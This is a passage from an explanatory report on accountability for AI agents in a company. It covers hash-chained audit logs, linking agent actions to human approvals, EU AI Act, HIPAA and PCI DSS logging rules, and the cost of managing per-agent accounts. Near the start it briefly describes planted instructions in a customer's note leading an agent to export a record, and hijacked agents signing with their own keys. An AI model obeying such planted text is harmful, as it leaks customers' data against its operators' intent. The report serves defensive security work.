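If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches. If they recalculate that fingerprint, entry 501's stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

An intruder who controls the logging program can get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 500 onward. They can also delete the most recent entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. To catch both, the company has to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system the intruder doesn't control. If it copies the fingerprint every hour, an intruder can change at most about an hour of the log without leaving a mismatch.

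Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, how to tie actions back to a human's authorization, and how to ensure non-repudiation, so that nobody can plausibly deny an action later. Append-only storage and hash chains protect records of actions fairly well, at least once an entry exists. Digital signatures add limited assurance, because a hijacked agent still signs with its usual key.

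An action can be tied to a person only if that person approved something specific. If a clerk approves a batch of 30 reminders, the company can store the approval with a fingerprint of the batch. The company could later prove that the clerk approved exactly those 30 messages, but not that the clerk read them.

None of this records intent. A log can show that the agent read a customer's note and then exported a record, but not that the note caused the export. Investigators can sometimes test whether it did, if the log includes the text the agent read. (NIST's project lists tracking prompts and data sources among its areas of interest.) They could rerun the task in a copy of the system, with and without the note. A single rerun proves little, because agents' behavior varies. But if the agent exported the record in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note would almost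 certainly be the cause.

### What the law requires

Existing rules cover parts of this, though their authors mostly had people or conventional software in mind.

| Rule | Identities | Logs | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | No general rule | Automatic, and kept for at least six months | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | A unique name or number to identify and track each user | Activity in systems that hold electronic health data | In force, with a revision projected for July 2027 |
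| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances | Everything individuals do with administrative access | In force |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The reminder agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would be.

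The European Union changed the dates in July 2026. The duty now starts on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

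Both the system's provider and the organization using it (the "deployer") must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duty, and Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the provider's. Six months isn't especially long, since about five months passed between the first intrusion and the last thefts in the Salesloft case, and an investigator would have needed logs from nearly the whole six-month period.

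Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the log to identify an agent, a run or a user. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the results. The text also doesn't explicitly require tamper-proof storage.

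*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which such logs don't capture. The paper seems right about what investigators need, but its claim about compliance is a legal interpretation rather than a ruling.

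Under HIPAA, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires organizations to limit access to the "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, assign a unique name or number for tracking user identity, and record and examine activity. The section doesn't say whether an AI agent counts as a user. The US Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) interprets the rule as covering actions taken "by or on behalf of that user". On that reading, a hospital that lets an agent fetch records for a nurse should be able to trace the request to the nurse. A shared agent account with no user field would make that difficult.

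The US health department has proposed a stricter rule, but final action isn't projected until July 2027. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists the revision as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) adds that the earlier target was May 2026 and that these dates are only projections.

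PCI DSS has the most detailed rules on shared accounts. Logs must cover everything an individual does with administrative access, including any interactive use of a service account, according to *10.2.1.2 Audit logs capture all actions taken by any individual* in WithPCI's unofficial copy of the standard. Requirement 8.2.2, also in WithPCI, allows shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances and only while those last. Management must approve the use, someone must document the reason, and every action must be attributable to an individual user. Requirement 8.6.1, which is similar but covers people who log in through service accounts, became mandatory after March 31, 2025.

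These two requirements may not apply if the 20 agents share a service account that no person can log in to. Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance, explains that they cover service accounts only if a person can log in and use them interactively. If an agent uses a clerk's account instead, every entry has an individual's name on it and appears compliant. But the PCI Security Standards Council says the purpose is to hold individuals accountable for their actions, and the clerk may not have done anything.

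### Volume, privacy and cost

Logs with all of these fields take up little space. If the company's 100 daily runs each make ten calls, and the orchestrator, the tool and the target each write 2 kilobytes about every call, the logs grow by 6 megabytes a day, or about 1.1 gigabytes in six months.

Keeping everything the model reads takes far more storage. At 400 kilobytes a call, the company would collect 400 megabytes a day and about 73 gigabytes in six months. That still fits on a laptop, but a company with a thousand times as many calls would have 73 terabytes to store and search. Much of the text would be repeated, because an agent rereads the earlier part of its task at every step. The orchestrator could avoid this by saving only the new text each time.

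Privacy is the more serious objection. If a log contains the text of customer records, a thief can steal them from the log without getting into the customer database. Google's format leaves out user-generated data such as file contents, and may also omit parts of a request that are too large or too sensitive. Google sometimes redacts the user's email address, which protects the user but makes it harder to tell who acted.

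The company could log that the agent exported record 4821 without logging what was in it. It could also store a fingerprint of the exported file, so that an investigator could check whether a suspicious file found later was the same one. (Fingerprints don't hide short values such as phone numbers, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and compare.) The company could keep the text the agent read in a separate store that fewer people can open, and delete it sooner. But any planted instructions would be in that text. If the company deletes it after 30 days, someone who investigates in the third month can establish who exported the record and for which task, but probably not whether planted instructions caused the export.

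The log also affects the clerks, because a record of everything they ask their agents to do is a detailed record of their work. The EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system, but it doesn't require a separate notice about the logs.

Changing the target systems will probably cost the most. Adding a run identifier to the orchestrator's log is easy, but an old billing system may store only an account name. The company could save money by upgrading only the systems where agents can make payments or delete or change things, but that would miss attacks like the one on GitHub, where most of the damage came from reading.

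If an old system can log only an account name, agents need separate accounts to be told apart in its log. Going from one account to 20 removes 4.3 of the 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Removing the other 2.3 bits would take 100 accounts, one for each combination of agent and task type.

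## What large numbers of accounts cost to run

Someone has to look after every account a company creates. The work on each one is small, but much of it recurs, and people tend to skip it when they're busy.

### The life of an account

The times in this table are invented, but they give a rough idea of where the hours go.

| Stage | What someone has to do | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Explain what the agent will do and which permissions it needs | 15 minutes, once |
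| Approval | Weigh the risk and agree to the request | 15 minutes, once |
| Ownership | Find a person to answer for the account and record their name | 15 minutes, once |
| Creation | Set up the account, connect the agent and test it | 45 minutes, once |
| Credential rotation | Replace the key with a new one | 15 minutes, four times a year |
| Access review | Check that the agent still needs each permission | 15 minutes, four times a year |
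| Change | Add or remove permissions as the agent's work changes | 30 minutes, twice a year |
| Removal | Disable the account, cancel its key and check that nothing else depends on it | 30 minutes, once |

If an account lasts two years, it needs an average of four hours of work a year, one for the one-time steps and three for the recurring ones.

Rotating keys is the riskiest routine step. An administrator creates a second key, gives it to every program that uses the account, checks that they all work and then cancels the old key. Any program that still has the old key stops working. If 20 agents share one account, the administrator has to update all 20 before cancelling the old key. Giving each agent its own account means 20 rotations instead of one, but a mistake in any of them stops only one agent.

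Removing an agent's account is the easiest step to forget. In *Governing AI Agent Identities*, Borah (2026), who works for the security vendor Akto, points out that companies have a routine for employees who join, change jobs or leave, but no equivalent for agents. Borah gives the example of a support agent that got its token from an existing role during a two-week pilot. The agent stayed after the pilot ended, and its token could still read the whole customer table, although the agent needed only one kind of lookup.

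Having many accounts makes it harder to remove an agent completely. With 300 accounts, each agent has 15. If an administrator has a 99% chance of remembering to remove each one, the chance of missing at least one is about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵). With one account per agent, that chance is 1%.

### Hours per year

The yearly cost in hours is roughly:

H = N × h + F

N is the number of accounts, h is the hours of work per account, and F is the fixed number of hours spent building and maintaining automation, which is zero if people do everything by hand. Suppose automation takes 150 hours a year and cuts the work per account from four hours to one.

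| Accounts | Reviews at 15 minutes each | Reviews if broad accounts take longer | All stages by hand | All stages with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 101 hours | 4 hours | 151 hours |
| 20 | 20 hours | 113 hours | 80 hours | 170 hours |
| 60 | 60 hours | 140 hours | 240 hours | 210 hours |
| 300 | 300 hours | 300 hours | 1,200 hours | 450 hours |

Automation pays for itself when the hours it saves on individual accounts exceed its fixed cost:

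N = 150 / (4 − 1) = 50 accounts

The company would do better to manage accounts by hand if it had 20 and to automate if it had 60. With 300, automation would save 750 hours a year, a large part of one person's job. If automation took 300 hours instead of 150, the company would need 100 accounts to break even. But a company that already automates its other service accounts has done most of the fixed work, so automation could be worthwhile even for a few agents.

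The second column understates the time it takes to review broad accounts, because nobody can properly review in 15 minutes an account that opens 12 systems. The third column assumes that each review takes 10 minutes for the account itself, plus 5 minutes for every combination of agent, system and task type that the account covers. Under that assumption, 300 accounts take about three times as long to review as one, rather than 300 times as long. The two columns for all stages use the second column's simpler assumption, so they also understate the work that broad accounts require.

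There is little evidence on how many hours this work takes. The closest figure is for TLS certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. Palo Alto Networks, which sells identity security, estimates in its *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) that managing 1,000 certificates takes roughly 4,000 hours. It expects this to rise to 48,000 hours for companies that still renew by hand when the maximum certificate lifetime falls from 398 days to 47.

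The first figure is four hours per certificate, the same as the assumption for accounts. The second is probably too high, because Palo Alto Networks multiplies by twelve, the top of its own range of eight to twelve. The lifetime falls by a factor of about 8.5, which would bring the total to 34,000 hours. Certificates also need different work from accounts. The main surveys of machine accounts report how many organizations skip the work on accounts, not how long it takes, so the hours in the table are better for comparing arrangements than for setting a budget.

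### How organizations keep up

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) found that 92% of organizations fail to rotate most of their machine credentials every 90 days, the figure that news reports quote most. SANS, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals, about 85% of them in the United States. Sponsors supported the research but had no part in designing the survey or analyzing the results, according to *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026).

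SANS found that 8% of organizations rotate more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and the 92% figure covers everyone else. Greene reports that 59% rotate fewer than half, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* adds that 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 18% rotate between half and three-quarters, so the 59% is a better measure than the 92% of how many organizations leave most credentials unchanged.

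Infosecurity Magazine reports that organizations put off rotation because they fear breaking their service accounts. The fear is reasonable if they don't know which programs use each key. It also fits the Delinea survey, in which most respondents said they needed standing access to meet uptime expectations.

Rotating keys every 90 days offers only modest protection. If a thief steals a key at a random point in the cycle, it will work for another 45 days on average. The Salesloft Drift intruders took about ten days to export their victims' data. Borah recommends credentials that expire before the company would usually detect an intrusion, which for many companies would mean within hours or days.

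Organizations seem to handle retiring agents even worse. In a survey the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published on April 21, only 21% of organizations had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The Alliance calls the leftover permissions and credentials "retirement debt". It surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the project and helped write the questions.

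In the same survey, 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an organization that finds an agent then knows about it, and one that never looks will report no discoveries. The 68% who were highly confident in their visibility may have been confident because they had been searching. Still, the finding suggests that many companies don't know how many agents they have, so they can't fill in N in the formula above.

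These unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). An employee can set up an agent in either place without asking the people who manage accounts. If each official account takes a week to approve, more employees will probably set up agents without asking.

### Why counts of machine identities differ

Palo Alto Networks counts an average of 109 machine identities for every human. SC Media reports that the research firm Gartner puts the ratio at slightly more than 80 to 1 in many enterprises, and Borah says it is more than 50 to 1. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gives a ratio of 10 to 1.

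The ratios differ partly because the sources count different things. Suppose the accounts agent has one certificate and three accounts, each with its own key. One inventory might list one agent, another might list three accounts, and a third might list seven items by including the keys and the certificate. Microsoft counted workload identities with access to cloud infrastructure, which leaves out much of what a company uses elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks includes certificates, tokens and secrets, as well as 79 AI agent identities per human. Without the agents, its ratio would be 30 to 1.

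The methods differ too. Microsoft used data from more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems. For Palo Alto Networks, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries in March and April 2026. About 86% were senior managers or executives, who are unlikely to have counted service accounts themselves. A few companies reporting very large numbers can also raise an average far above what a typical company has.

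The figure of 79 agents per human is hard to believe for ordinary companies. A firm with 100 employees would have 7,900 agents. Nudge Security found a median of seven agents among organizations that had any. Nudge looked at agents that employees build inside other software, so it may have missed many. Some of Palo Alto Networks' respondents may also have counted every copy or run of an agent separately.

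At 10 machine identities per employee, one of the lower ratios, a company with 500 employees already has 5,000, and another 300 accounts would increase that by 6%. But Palo Alto Networks' respondents expect 85% more agents within a year. At that rate, the company's 20 agents would become 37, and having an account for each combination of agent, system and task type would require 555 accounts instead of 300.

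### Whether narrow permissions stay narrow

The company might do all this work and still end up with broad permissions. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, describes how this happens. An agent gets an access error, someone adds the missing permission without checking whether the agent should have it, and nobody removes it.

Extra permissions can build up quickly. If each narrow account has a 5% chance per quarter of getting one that stays, about a third of the accounts will be broader than they should be after two years (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%), or about 100 out of 300.

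As mentioned earlier, cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many. These figures show that the permissions were excessive, but not that they started narrow and became broad.

Microsoft (2023) announced the 1% figure in a blog post on March 30. The full report explains why it is so low. The main cloud platforms had more than 40,000 permissions between them, and over half of the identities were "super admins", which held every permission. A super admin who used 400 different permissions would still be using only 1%. More than 60% of identities had also used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. The figure is therefore good evidence about administrator rights and abandoned accounts, but weak evidence about accounts that started out narrow.

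Later and competing measurements of the share of permissions used are also low. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, which counted 209 million identities in its customers' clouds in 2023, puts the share at 2%. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports that Permiso found 5.3% across all users and roles in 2022. Both companies found that most permissions go unused, though both sell security products for this problem.

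However, the percentage of permissions used is a poor guide to danger. If the reminder agent uses three of its four permissions, the figure is a high 75%, but a hijacked agent could still cancel customers' debts if the fourth permission lets it issue credit notes.

In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) studied 447,000 workflows, which are automated jobs that test or publish code, in almost 214,000 GitHub repositories. GitHub gave these jobs permission to write to the repository by default. Developers had set permissions explicitly for only about 900 of them (0.2%). Some of the others may have needed to write, for example to publish a release, so the share with too much access is probably somewhat lower than 99.8%.

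The researchers identified the repositories from activity between 2019 and July 2021, so the figure doesn't describe GitHub's current settings. But it suggests that few developers will narrow an account that starts out broad and works. A company that wants narrow accounts should make narrow permissions the default, so that developers have to ask for the permissions they need instead of remembering to remove the ones they don't.

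Finding out whether narrow permissions last would require recording what a group of agents are allowed to do when they start and checking again a year later, which none of these studies did. Palo Alto Networks comes closest to describing the problem, reporting that 56% of respondents say they can't effectively and continuously enforce least privilege for service accounts. It describes the usual compromise as "broad access first, cleanup later".

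### What makes each account cheaper

A template lets the company define permissions once for many accounts. Suppose the 20 agents fall into four groups of five, and the agents in each group do the same types of task. The company could then create its 300 accounts from 60 templates, 15 for each group. Reviewing each template for 15 minutes a quarter would take 60 hours a year, though someone would still have to check that each account matched its template.

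Many companies keep such templates as policy as code, which means writing permissions in text files that software applies to the systems. An administrator changes a line in the file to let the reminder job read delivery records. A colleague can see what changed before approving it, and the file's history shows who approved it and when. The same software can find accounts that someone changed by hand and restore the permissions set in the file.

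Trimming permissions based on usage reduces the work of reviews. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads the logs of a role's activity and drafts a policy that covers only that activity. AWS advises running such reviews every quarter. But an agent that prepares annual financial statements may not use its permissions for most of the year, so a quarterly check would flag them for removal. The agent's owner, who may know about the annual job, should therefore confirm each removal.

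Accounts can be set to expire automatically unless someone renews them every three months, whereas a forgotten ordinary account keeps its access. Expiry will occasionally cause an outage when nobody renews an account that is still in use, so the owner should get a warning well before the date. The company can also avoid creating most of the accounts by using just-in-time tokens, although it still has to maintain the rules for issuing the tokens.

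The SCIM standard helps mainly with creating and removing accounts. When an administrator disables the accounts agent in the company's central directory, the directory sends each connected system a request to disable the agent's account there. This largely keeps administrators from forgetting one account out of 15, but only in systems that support SCIM.

Automation seems better as an addition to scheduled reviews than as a replacement, though some vendors argue it should replace them. Ganesh Mallaya of AppViewX told SC Media that quarterly reviews stop working when companies create identities faster than staff can schedule meetings about them. He recommends watching for unusual events, such as an API key that is suddenly used at 2 a.m. after months of inactivity. This would catch some stolen keys sooner than a review, but it wouldn't flag an unneeded permission that nobody has used yet.

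### What automation can't fix

If 10 people each own 30 of the 300 accounts and two of them leave in a year, 60 accounts have nobody responsible for them. With 20 accounts split the same way, it would be four. Kevin Surace of TokenCore, also quoted by SC Media, recommends automatically revoking identities that have no owner. That is safe for an account nobody uses, but it could stop the reminder job when its owner in accounting leaves the company. The company could name a team as the owner instead, or ask managers to reassign accounts before an employee's last day.

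Every account made from a template also inherits its mistakes. If the mail template lets agents write to any address, all 20 agents can do so. A reviewer who only compares accounts with their template will approve them all because they match. The company can, however, correct every account by fixing the template once. AWS also recommends permission boundaries, which limit what a role can do even if someone gets its policy wrong. A boundary that excludes payments would stop agents from making them even if the template allowed it.

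Platforms usually limit how many accounts or roles a customer can create, and these limits vary and change over time. If a platform allowed 100 accounts per project, for example, the company would need three projects for its 300 accounts, unless the provider agreed to raise the limit. Administrators would then have to apply policies and collect logs in more places. A company should check its platforms' limits before deciding to give every type of task its own account.

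Older systems may not support any of this automation. Adam Ochayon of Oasis Security told SC Media that each online service has its own keys and accounts, with no central place to look, and that some applications come with credentials built in. Suppose 3 of the company's 12 systems need manual work and the 300 accounts are spread evenly. At four hours each, the 75 accounts on those systems would take 300 hours a year. The other 225 accounts would take 375 hours, including the 150 hours for automation. The manual systems would be a quarter of the total but account for 44% of the work.

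The company could avoid most of that by keeping one account on each older system and putting a broker in front of it. Three accounts would need about 12 hours a year instead of 300, though someone would also have to run the broker and maintain its rules.
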